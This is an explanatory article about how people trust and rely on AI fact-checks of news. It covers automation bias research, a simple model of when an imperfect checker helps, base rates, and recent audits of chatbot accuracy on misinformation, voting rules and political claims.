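# Trust and reliance when AI corrects misinformation

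## Trust, reliance and when an imperfect fact-checker helps

An AI fact check is a language model's judgement on whether a claim is true, usually with reasons and sometimes with sources. People now get these from chatbots, AI-written summaries above search results and bots that reply to posts on social media. Whether they leave people better informed depends partly on how often the verdict (true, false or unsure) is right. It also depends on what people do with right and wrong verdicts, which psychologists were studying in flight simulators and forecasting games long before language models existed.

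On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The news was true but looked much like a made-up headline. Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it that morning. ChatGPT and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot got it right, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Wired tested the free default versions shortly before 9 am Eastern time, as the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* show. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation.

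Two days later the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question and got the correct answer. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) says this was probably because the system searched the web the second time. Someone who read the headline on the first morning, half believed it and asked ChatGPT would have come away worse informed, with a false explanation of how misinformation had fooled them.

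### How an AI fact check is made

*Automated Fact Checking* (2018), a survey of the early technical work, describes a fact-checker's job as finding evidence, understanding the context of a claim and working out what can be inferred from the evidence. The aim of automation was to reduce this work for people. The work grows with the number of claims, and Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*, want methods that scale because both user-written and machine-written content have increased hugely.

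*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) recounts that earlier automatic fact-checkers mostly failed on material far from their training data. Language models that can search the web handle a much wider range of material. Meanwhile, social media companies have moved away from human fact-checkers, partly under political pressure in the United States, and have added chatbots to their platforms.

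*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides automated fact-checking into four steps, and a chatbot's answer still goes through something like them. The first step, claim detection, is finding a statement in a speech, article or feed that can be checked and is worth checking. "Burglaries rose by 12% last year" is such a statement, but "crime is out of control" hardly qualifies. A person who types a question into a chatbot has already done this step.

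Then the system retrieves evidence, now usually by searching the web. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) states that the later steps assume the retrieved documents are factual. A checker that retrieves inaccurate documents can therefore reason soundly and still reach a wrong verdict. Next, the system decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to decide. Last, it writes a justification for the reader.

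The chatbot that He and colleagues built for their experiments is fairly representative of current practice. It ran on GPT 5.1, could send several queries to a search service and received up to 25 results for each. It was instructed to open with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", stay under 300 words, and cite at least three sources, including one or two from fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. The searches cost about six cents per headline, or $0.48 for each participant's eight headlines, and the cost of running the language model was not significant. The chatbot relied partly on expensive fact-checks that people had already done.

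In the Maduro case, the error probably came from retrieval. Live search takes time and computing power, so chatbot companies use automatic routing to decide whether to search for each query. CJR notes that they do not disclose how the routing works. A model that doesn't search relies on its training data, which ended in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used. Readers can't see these steps, and the answer is written just as fluently when one of them fails.

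### Trust and reliance are different things

*Trust* is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system or believe a statement. *Reliance* is behaviour, whether the person actually follows what the system says. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two apart. The distinction matters because people may follow a bad recommendation for reasons other than trust, such as making a mistake or not wanting to be responsible for the decision. The researchers measured reliance by having participants choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and asked about trust separately.

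In this literature, "trust" can also refer to trust in either the news or the chatbot. He and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in a *headline* on a five-point scale before and after a conversation with the chatbot. A change in that rating is a change in belief about the news, and is only indirect evidence of the participant's opinion of the chatbot.

*Over-reliance* means following a system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms are best read as describing only the outcome. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer aids in health care, object that "over-reliance" implies the user trusted the aid too much, which leads organisations to respond with training or new procedures when the error may have had another cause.

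*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with a system's actual accuracy. A person who knows that a chatbot is right 85% of the time, and trusts it to that degree on every claim, is calibrated on average but can't tell which 15% of its verdicts are wrong. For that, they need some sign when they read a verdict that this particular one is less reliable.

To measure whether people end up better informed, researchers often use *discernment*, which is the percentage of true headlines a person believes (or would share) minus the percentage of false ones. Someone who believes 80% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 50 points. If a warning campaign lowers those figures to 60% and 10%, the person falls for fewer falsehoods, but their discernment is still 50 points because they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. When a test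 contains equal numbers of true and false headlines, accuracy equals one half plus half the discernment, so the two measures carry the same information. For example, a person who is right 70% of the time has a discernment of 40 points.

### What people do with a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a test with 80 students. They worked through simulated flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges were always accurate.

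Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Skitka calls these omission errors. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted each one. These are commission errors. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six instructions.

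These students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, which is hard to explain with a simple account of trust. They put its reliability at roughly 82%, when it was 94% both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions.

The aid still did more good than harm. In the NASA report's figures, students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without. Subtracting the scores shows that aided students gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. The abstract of the journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), reports that unaided participants outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid, but that comparison probably concerns the events on which the aid failed.

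Both kinds of error have counterparts in fact-checking. People make a commission error when they believe a wrong verdict despite contrary evidence they could have checked, and an omission error when they let a false post through because nothing flagged it.

A second line of research found people turning away from machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants forecast how well business students would do or how US states ranked by airline passengers. Participants then bet their bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, which in most of the studies meant their own. The model was more accurate in every study, and in the airline task its error was about half as large. But participants who had first seen the model's forecasts alongside the correct answers were less likely to bet on it than those who had not.

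Of the 741 participants who watched both the model and the human, 610 had seen the model do better. Even that group bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though one of the four comparisons was not statistically significant. Watching the human err did not lower people's opinion of the human as much. Attitudes and behaviour differed here too. People who had seen the model perform reported about equal confidence in the model and the human, but they mostly bet on the human.

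Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the reverse. In their first experiment 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice (163 pounds; the truth was 164) and guessed again. Some read that the number came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The measure was weight on advice, the distance a person moved divided by the distance they could have moved:

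weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A person who starts at 143 pounds and ends at 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 0.45. Participants gave the advice this weight on average when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 when the same number was labelled as coming from people. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the result of one of their later experiments, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

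The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants in that experiment had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and they were comparing one outside adviser with another. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. It also weakened among professional forecasters, which made them less accurate. Dietvorst's participants mostly chose the model before they had seen it make errors. A plausible reading is that people start out fairly willing to take a machine's advice but quickly become less willing once they see it make a mistake.

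It is uncertain how far this aversion carries over to fact-checking. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every forecast. A person who asks a chatbot about a headline rarely gets the right answer afterward and may never learn that a verdict was wrong, so they may not have the experience that produces aversion.

He and colleagues summarise two further effects from research on warning labels. The *tainted truth effect*, for which they cite Freeze and colleagues (2021), is a drop in belief in accurate news when a label wrongly warns against it. The *implied truth effect*, which they take from Pennycook and colleagues (2020), occurs when some false posts carry warnings and readers take the unlabelled ones as true, as though somebody had checked them. Both effects matter more when people follow the verdicts, and participants in He and colleagues' study changed their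 trust in headlines after wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

### A simple model

Simple arithmetic can show whether an imperfect checker helps. Suppose each claim is either true or false, a person judging alone is right with probability *p*, and the checker is right with probability *q*, independently of the person. When the two agree, the person's judgment doesn't change. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the person switches to the checker's verdict with probability *a* if it is right and *b* if it is wrong.

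The person gains when they were wrong, the checker was right and they switched, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*qa*. They lose when they were right, the checker was wrong and they switched, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*)*b*. So

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*qa* − *p*(1 − *q*)*b*

In these terms *b* is the rate of over-reliance and 1 − *a* the rate of under-reliance, both counted over disagreements.

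If the person cannot tell good verdicts from bad ones, *a* and *b* are the same number, *r*, and the expression becomes *r*(*q* − *pq* − *p* + *pq*), which simplifies to *r*(*q* − *p*). The checker therefore helps only if it is more accurate than the person. How readily the person follows it affects the size of the gain or loss, but not which of the two occurs.

| Person alone (*p*) | Checker (*q*) | Follows right verdicts (*a*) | Follows wrong verdicts (*b*) | Gained | Lost | Accuracy afterwards |
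|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 15.3 points | 6.3 points | 79% |
| 70% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10.8 points | 16.8 points | 64% |
| 70% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10.8 points | 5.6 points | about 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 points | 8.1 points | 87% |

The first two rows show an indiscriminate person, who gains 9 points with a good checker and loses 6 with a poor one. In the third row, the checker is just as poor, but the person follows only one in five of its wrong verdicts and gains about 5 points. In the last row, a well-informed person uses the good checker and does worse than without it. The same product can therefore help one reader and harm another, even when both follow it equally readily.

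Rearranging the formula shows that the checker helps whenever *a*/*b*, a measure of the person's selectivity, is greater than *p*(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *p*)*q*). For a person at 70% and a checker at 60%, that threshold is about 1.56, so the checker helps someone who follows 60% of the right verdicts only if they follow at most 38% of the wrong ones. Selectivity is also the only way to be more accurate than either the person or the checker alone, because someone who follows every verdict ends up with the checker's accuracy, *q*.

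The real values have to be measured, and *q* in particular varies. The purpose-built bots in the study by He and colleagues labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the bot and the kind of headline. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by other countries, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models when it asked them about fake content and false claims.

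### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is that it has no place for an unsure verdict. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grok, the chatbot on X, repeatedly identified an altered photograph from a White House dinner as authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence.

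"Unsure" answers can help a lot. Suppose the poor checker from the table, which is right on 60 claims in 100 and wrong on 40, instead says "unsure" on 20 of them, 15 of which it would have got wrong. It now gives 55 right verdicts and 25 wrong ones. If people ignore the unsure ones, the indiscriminate person's loss of 6 points shrinks to 0.6. But it is doubtful that people would ignore them. He and colleagues found that "Unverifiable" verdicts generally lowered trust in both true and false headlines, although for true headlines the direction differed between their two experiments. If readers take "unsure" to mean "probably false", these answers will make them doubt true claims too.

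Independence is also a simplification, because people and language models may well stumble over the same claims, such as a story so new that little evidence exists. Suppose this makes them right together more often than chance would, by some amount *c*. Both kinds of disagreement then become rarer by *c*. For an indiscriminate person the two reductions cancel, so the rule that *q* must exceed *p* still holds. A selective person loses *c*(*a* − *b*), because there are fewer of the disagreements they could have benefited from.

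The model also holds *p* fixed, which Skitka's results suggest is too optimistic. With an aid present, students missed far more of the events it failed to announce, which amounts to a fall in their own unaided accuracy. People who have a fact-checker may likewise read less carefully. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, *a* and *b* also vary, because a visible mistake lowers both and the person then rejects good verdicts along with bad ones.

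Finally, people hold beliefs with varying confidence. In the model, nothing changes when the person and the checker agree. But a wrong verdict that confirms a wrong belief presumably makes the person more confident in it, and a count of right and wrong answers does not include that harm.

### Base rates

How many of a checker's warnings are wrong depends on how many claims are false, as well as on the checker's accuracy. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, 50 of them false, and the checker is right 90% of the time on both true and false posts. It flags 45 of the 50 false posts and 95 of the 950 true ones. Just under a third of its 140 flags are correct, and it casts doubt on about two accurate posts for every false one it catches.

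This follows from the proportions and would hold for any checker with those error rates. To make even half of its flags correct while still catching 45 falsehoods, the checker would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of true posts to under 5%. The simple model gives the same warning from another side. Somebody who believes everything in this feed is right 95% of the time, so a checker at 90% is the less accurate party, and following it indiscriminately makes things worse by that measure. (The measure counts every error alike. If believing one dangerous falsehood costs more than doubting several true posts, the checker may still be worth having.)

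The posts without flags are more reliable, since 855 of the 860 are true. But that figure holds only if the checker has examined every post. If it examines half the feed, more than half of the false posts carry no flag, and readers who assume an unflagged post is true are making the implied-truth mistake.

Wrong flags on authentic material do occur. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector for AI-made images had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five cases are not enough to estimate the detector's error rate, and a poster's word is not proof, but each of the 95 wrong flags would look like this, with an official-looking warning on a true picture.

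People probably ask mostly about claims they doubt, so the share of false claims should be higher among those they submit for checking than in a feed. If half of 1,000 submitted posts are false, the same checker correctly flags 450 false posts and wrongly flags 50 true ones, so 90% of its flags are right. People who ask are also less sure than usual, and when their own judgement is no better than chance, even a checker that is right 60% of the time improves on it. Experiments such as He and colleagues', in which half the headlines were false, are closer to this situation than to ordinary scrolling.

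But there is no reason to expect the checker to keep its 90%. The true stories that people doubt are the surprising ones, such as the overnight capture of a president, and a checker without fresh evidence may fail on exactly these. Some people also ask without wanting an answer. In September 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories described posts on X made to look like screenshots of New York Post headlines, with captions asking Grok whether the story was real. Its article *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026) traces the posts to an account whose profile called it parody and satire, and treats the question as bait for the chatbot. Such requests come from people who were never in doubt, and they raise the share of false claims that Grok receives.

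## Tests of how often chatbots judge claims correctly

In an accuracy audit, researchers ask a chatbot questions whose answers they already know and count how many it gets right. This gives an estimate of *q* in the simple model, and the estimates vary widely. In one 2026 audit, no chatbot endorsed more than 4% of the misleading claims it was given, while in a 2025 evaluation a well-known model correctly labelled about a quarter of political claims. Differences between models explain some of this gap, but differences in how researchers choose claims, word prompts and score answers probably explain more.

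### How an audit works

Researchers usually test chatbots on claims that professional fact-checkers have already judged, which saves a great deal of work. As a result, the tests mostly cover claims that someone thought worth checking, and the chatbot may be able to find the answers online.

A test can present the same claim in different kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt asks whether something happened, a leading prompt assumes that it did, and a malicious prompt asks for help spreading the claim, such as by writing a news article that reports it as fact. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses all three. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this by saying that real users include people who want their assumptions confirmed and propagandists who want material. Real users do include such people, but a malicious prompt tests whether a model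 will write propaganda on request, and a model that does so might still call the claim false when asked about it directly.

Chatbots' answers are hard to score because they are rarely just "true" or "false". Huo describes how a test that NPR, the American public radio network, ran with NewsGuard in 2026 used three yes-or-no questions to score each answer: whether it began with an accurate reply or by challenging the false premise, whether it analysed the premise or the sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer with three yeses was classed as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete failure, and one with a mixture as "muddled".

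### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries

NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to four search engines.

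The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of the 180 chatbot answers (7%) failed completely, compared with 18 of the 120 pages of search results (15%). The remaining chatbot answers, a little under a fifth, were muddled.

NPR failed a page of search results only if all the relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with one sound article among several bad ones passed, although a reader might well have clicked on a bad one. The comparison was also lenient to the chatbots, because it did not count muddled answers against them. The 300 results come from only 15 narratives, so the chatbots' lead is less certain than it looks from the totals.

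On average, the AI-written summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them, but the products differed widely. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the narrative. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and mostly failed to debunk it. DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context and links. It also said it had already updated some of the responses. Bing no longer produces a summary for the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft. Repeating the test now would therefore probably give better results, even if the products had not improved on other questions.

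### Errors on pictures and videos

Over five months, Full Fact's staff recorded 39 major errors by chatbots asked about claims the charity was checking. Its analysis, published two days before NPR's, gives a gloomier impression, but Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

The list is more useful for the kind of error it contains, since most of the errors concern pictures and videos. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini accepted an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real. NPR's questions were about events, which a chatbot can look up in news reports, but nothing may have been written about a picture until somebody checks it.

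Some errors also continued after Full Fact had published its correction. The two versions of Gemini still treated the Artemis image as real, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. People were also sharing real footage of a 2020 market fire with a false caption, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly described the footage as AI-generated. Someone who believed this would be right to reject the caption, but for the wrong reason, and might later dismiss the same footage in an honest report.

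### Voting rules and daily news

Chatbots seem better at rejecting falsehoods than at giving complete answers to practical questions. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested both abilities for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism. In June 2026 they collected 2,400 answers about voting in ten US states. Six models each answered 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions per state, in both English and Spanish.

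All six chatbots refuted most of the misleading claims in the leading questions, and none affirmed more than 4% of them in English. Meta's Muse Spark hedged on 22% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on 18%. A language model scored the answers, and analysts who checked a 5% sample judged its scoring between 92% and 100% accurate. The scoring error could be as large as 8%, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

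On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, the overall figure fell to 55%, mostly because answers left out conditions and exceptions.

The ISD researchers treat the 12% of English answers that were outdated or inaccurate as capable of seriously misleading a voter. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear. By the researchers' own coding rules, a voter who followed an incomplete or unclear answer could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected, so 12% looks too low. But the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, where models are most likely to be out of date, so the figures probably overstate the problem for the country as a whole.

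The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini gave in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The rate was 76% for Gemini and averaged about 34% for the other three assistants.

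The 45% covers problems with sourcing, missing context and the mixing of opinion with fact as well as inaccuracy, though people often quote it as an error rate. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Some of the questions, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, have no agreed answer. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with AI products for audiences and want governments to regulate those products. This is a reason to want outside raters as well, though it doesn't make the ratings wrong.

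The BBC had run a smaller audit a few months earlier. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in that audit to 37% in the international round. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No second international round seems to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures.

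Full Fact staff have begun putting the same questions to several chatbots every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks of answers to 22 questions. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive topics. But models sometimes gave old figures as current ones, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and a handful of answers were clearly inconsistent over time. Daily repetition can catch such inconsistency. ISD asked each model each question only once, so its scores depend partly on which answer happened to come up.

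### Six thousand political claims

All these audits test finished products, so they make it hard to tell why a chatbot succeeds or fails. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead varied the resources available to each model. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on its six-step scale: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, or "pants on fire" for claims that are both false and ridiculous. They could also answer "not enough information".

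The researchers report *macro F1*, a score between 0 and 1. For each label, *precision* is the share of the claims given that label that deserved it, and *recall* is the share of the claims deserving the label that received it. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the best run, the model never applied "pants on fire" wrongly (precision 1.00) but missed over a third of the claims that deserved it (recall 0.64). Its F1 for that label was therefore 0.78, and its macro F1 was 0.92.

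Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. A program that answered "false" every time would get 31% of the claims right, since 1,931 are labeled false, but its macro F1 would be 0.08. GPT-4o, working from its training alone, got fewer right (27%) but had a macro F1 of 0.26. The table gives macro F1 for three models with different kinds of help. The curated store is a searchable collection of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, from which the model received the six closest matches to each claim.

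| Model | Alone | With web search | With curated store | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Reasoning at length before answering helped the models little. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.38, against 0.26 for GPT-4o, but the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse than the ordinary one. This would be expected if the models mostly lacked facts, because longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact, such as what a senator said about a budget in 2011.

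In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, web search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score but slightly lowered Gemini's. The researchers call the gains from search moderate overall. Gemini almost never cited a web page, which suggests that its search was hardly working in this set-up. GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article about the claim in 46% of its answers, so much of its improvement probably came from finding an answer that was already published.

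The measure behind the low scores without help treats "mostly false" as being just as wrong as "true" when PolitiFact's rating was "false". A score of 0.26 therefore doesn't mean that users would hear the opposite of the truth three times in four. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time on PolitiFact claims when the only labels were true and false.

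### Why the curated store helped most

Adding the store raised macro F1 by 233% on average across the models and settings. One reason is that the right article was among the six closest matches for 98% of the claims, whereas a web search may not return it. GPT-4o mini did worse with the store and web search together than with the store alone, so extra material from the open web can lower performance.

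The other reason is that each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model only had to recognise which of six summaries was about the claim and copy the label. It didn't have to guess where PolitiFact draws the line between "false" and "pants on fire". The task was still not trivial, since the smallest Llama model reached only 0.38 with six summaries.

The experiment by DeVerna and colleagues supports the claim that most models can find and apply a verdict that a person has already reached. Their broader conclusion, that models are limited by access to the right information and not by how they reason over it, needs a test in which models judge from good evidence with the verdicts removed. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, came closer to this by removing PolitiFact pages from the search results given to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.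 According to DeVerna and colleagues, search improved true-or-false judgements in that study, but accuracy on the six-step scale stayed low and inconsistent.

Despite this objection, curated sources are still useful in practice because false claims recur. When a politician repeats a line or an old video gets a new caption, a chatbot with a good archive can answer from work already done. Abu-Fadel reports related findings from Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, who tested models on false narratives with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may tend to pick narratives that are easier to refute, which would explain part of the gap.

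However, an archive has nothing about a claim made this morning, and the system needs to recognise that. The models in the PolitiFact evaluation were poor at this. DeVerna and colleagues counted "not enough information" as the correct answer when the right article was missing from the retrieved summaries, but models often gave a verdict anyway. They seldom used that label, and when they did, the right article had frequently been among the summaries. The article was missing for only about 3% of claims in the evaluation, but it would usually be missing for breaking news.

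### Why audits disagree

The age of the claims strongly affects the results. NewsGuard tests falsehoods in the month they are spreading and warns that repeating its audits later will give different results, because reliable reporting will have appeared by then. Most of the PolitiFact claims were years old. Excluding sourcing problems, the questions that produced the most problems in the EBU audit included those about fast-moving stories, such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

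Many audits also use only false claims, so they can't measure false alarms, where a chatbot calls a true claim false. A chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score in NPR's test. Such audits would also have missed ChatGPT's denial of the Maduro capture, which really happened. When most claims are true, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. The PolitiFact set contains both true and false claims, with about 60% on the false side of the scale.

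The wording of prompts also affects results. ISD's leading questions produced very few endorsements, whereas NewsGuard's totals include malicious prompts and so count compliance with those prompts as well as errors of judgement. Results also vary with the chatbots tested. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reported in 2026 that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time.

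"Failed to debunk" could include refusals as well as repeated falsehoods, and the treatment of refusals and "unsure" answers can reverse a result. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* compares audits from August 2024 and August 2025. Over that year, the share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of answers repeating a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, though debunks became more common too, as The Decoder points out. If every remaining answer was a debunk, the debunk rate went from 51% to 65%. The success rate then depends on what one does with the refusals:

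| Treatment of a refusal | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | 51% | 65% |
| Counts as a success | 82% | 65% |
| Left out of the total | 74% | 65% |

The chatbots improved under the first rule and got worse under the other two. An earlier NewsGuard audit shows how many refusals a headline figure can include. According to a summary republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 389 of 570 answers contained no misinformation, but 144 of those 389 were refusals.

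The right rule depends on how a refusal affects the reader. If people ignore refusals, refusals neither help nor harm, and the first two rows are both wrong. If "unsure" makes people more suspicious, as He and colleagues mostly found, it helps with false claims and hurts with true ones. Auditors can avoid choosing a rule by reporting correct verdicts, wrong verdicts and refusals separately, for true and for false claims.

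Audits go out of date quickly. Every model in the PolitiFact evaluation dates from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have replaced all of them, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0. Newer models have also replaced the assistants in the EBU audit and in NewsGuard's 2025 comparison. Many of the Gemini errors in Full Fact's list came from 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, but when ISD ran its test in June 2026, Google's default consumer model was 3.5 Flash. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since then. The advantage of having the right document should hold up longer than any particular score.

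### Right verdicts with wrong sources

A chatbot can reach the right verdict but cite a page that doesn't support it. It can also reach the wrong verdict by accurately repeating a page that is wrong. In the EBU audit, significant sourcing problems (31% of answers) were more common than significant accuracy problems (20%). Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for every other assistant. The prompts may have contributed to these sourcing problems, because they told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible.

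Huo mentions a paper from Washington University in St. Louis that found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated. The rest lacked citations, so they may have been true, but readers could not confirm them by following the links.

Citations are also a poor guide to whether a chatbot's verdict is right. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relation between how a model cites sources and how accurate it is. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were about equally accurate but cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that some chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 audit confused established publications with Russian imitations of them.

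Meta AI made a similar mistake in NPR's test. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally, it attributed the claim to a report in the magazine Le Point. Le Point had published no such report. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, so the attribution made a false claim look better supported than it was. The answer did say, in its sixth paragraph, that no official confirmation could be found.

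### From answers to readers

Such an answer might mislead someone who read only the opening, but not someone who read to the end. NPR scored the text but did not observe any readers. DeVerna and colleagues likewise say they did not measure effects on belief, trust or sharing.

Users can also change the answers they get. The ISD researchers sent single questions with no earlier conversation, whereas real users add context and argue back. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that he asks chatbots to re-examine the evidence and usually gets a better answer. *q* may be higher than in any audit for people who do this, and lower for people who keep pressing for the answer they want. Researchers can only measure *a* and *b*, the rates at which people follow right and wrong verdicts, by showing the verdicts to people.

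## Experiments with written verdicts

The simplest way to measure how people respond to AI fact checks is to prepare the verdicts in advance and show everyone the same text. This is less realistic than a conversation because participants can't ask follow-up questions, but the researchers know what each person read and whether the verdict was right. In the best-known experiment of this kind, fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5 did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The model could not search the web and rarely confirmed a true story.

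### The experiment with ChatGPT 3.5

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, analysed answers from 2,159 people in the United States. (The same researchers later led the PolitiFact evaluation.) Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines in random order. Twenty were true headlines from outlets such as the New York Times and Fox News, and twenty were false ones taken from the fact-checking site Snopes. Half of each kind favoured Democrats and half Republicans.

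A belief group said whether they thought each headline was true, and a sharing group said whether they would consider sharing it. The researchers kept the groups apart because asking people about truth changes what they are willing to share. Each group had four conditions. Some participants saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, some could choose to reveal that answer, and some saw a fact check written by a person.

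The researchers produced the AI checks by asking ChatGPT about each headline once, in January 2023, in the words a curious reader might use. They classed each reply as "true", "false" or "unsure". ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave an unsure answer on the other 2. It called only 3 of the 20 true headlines true and 4 false, and gave an unsure answer on the other 13.

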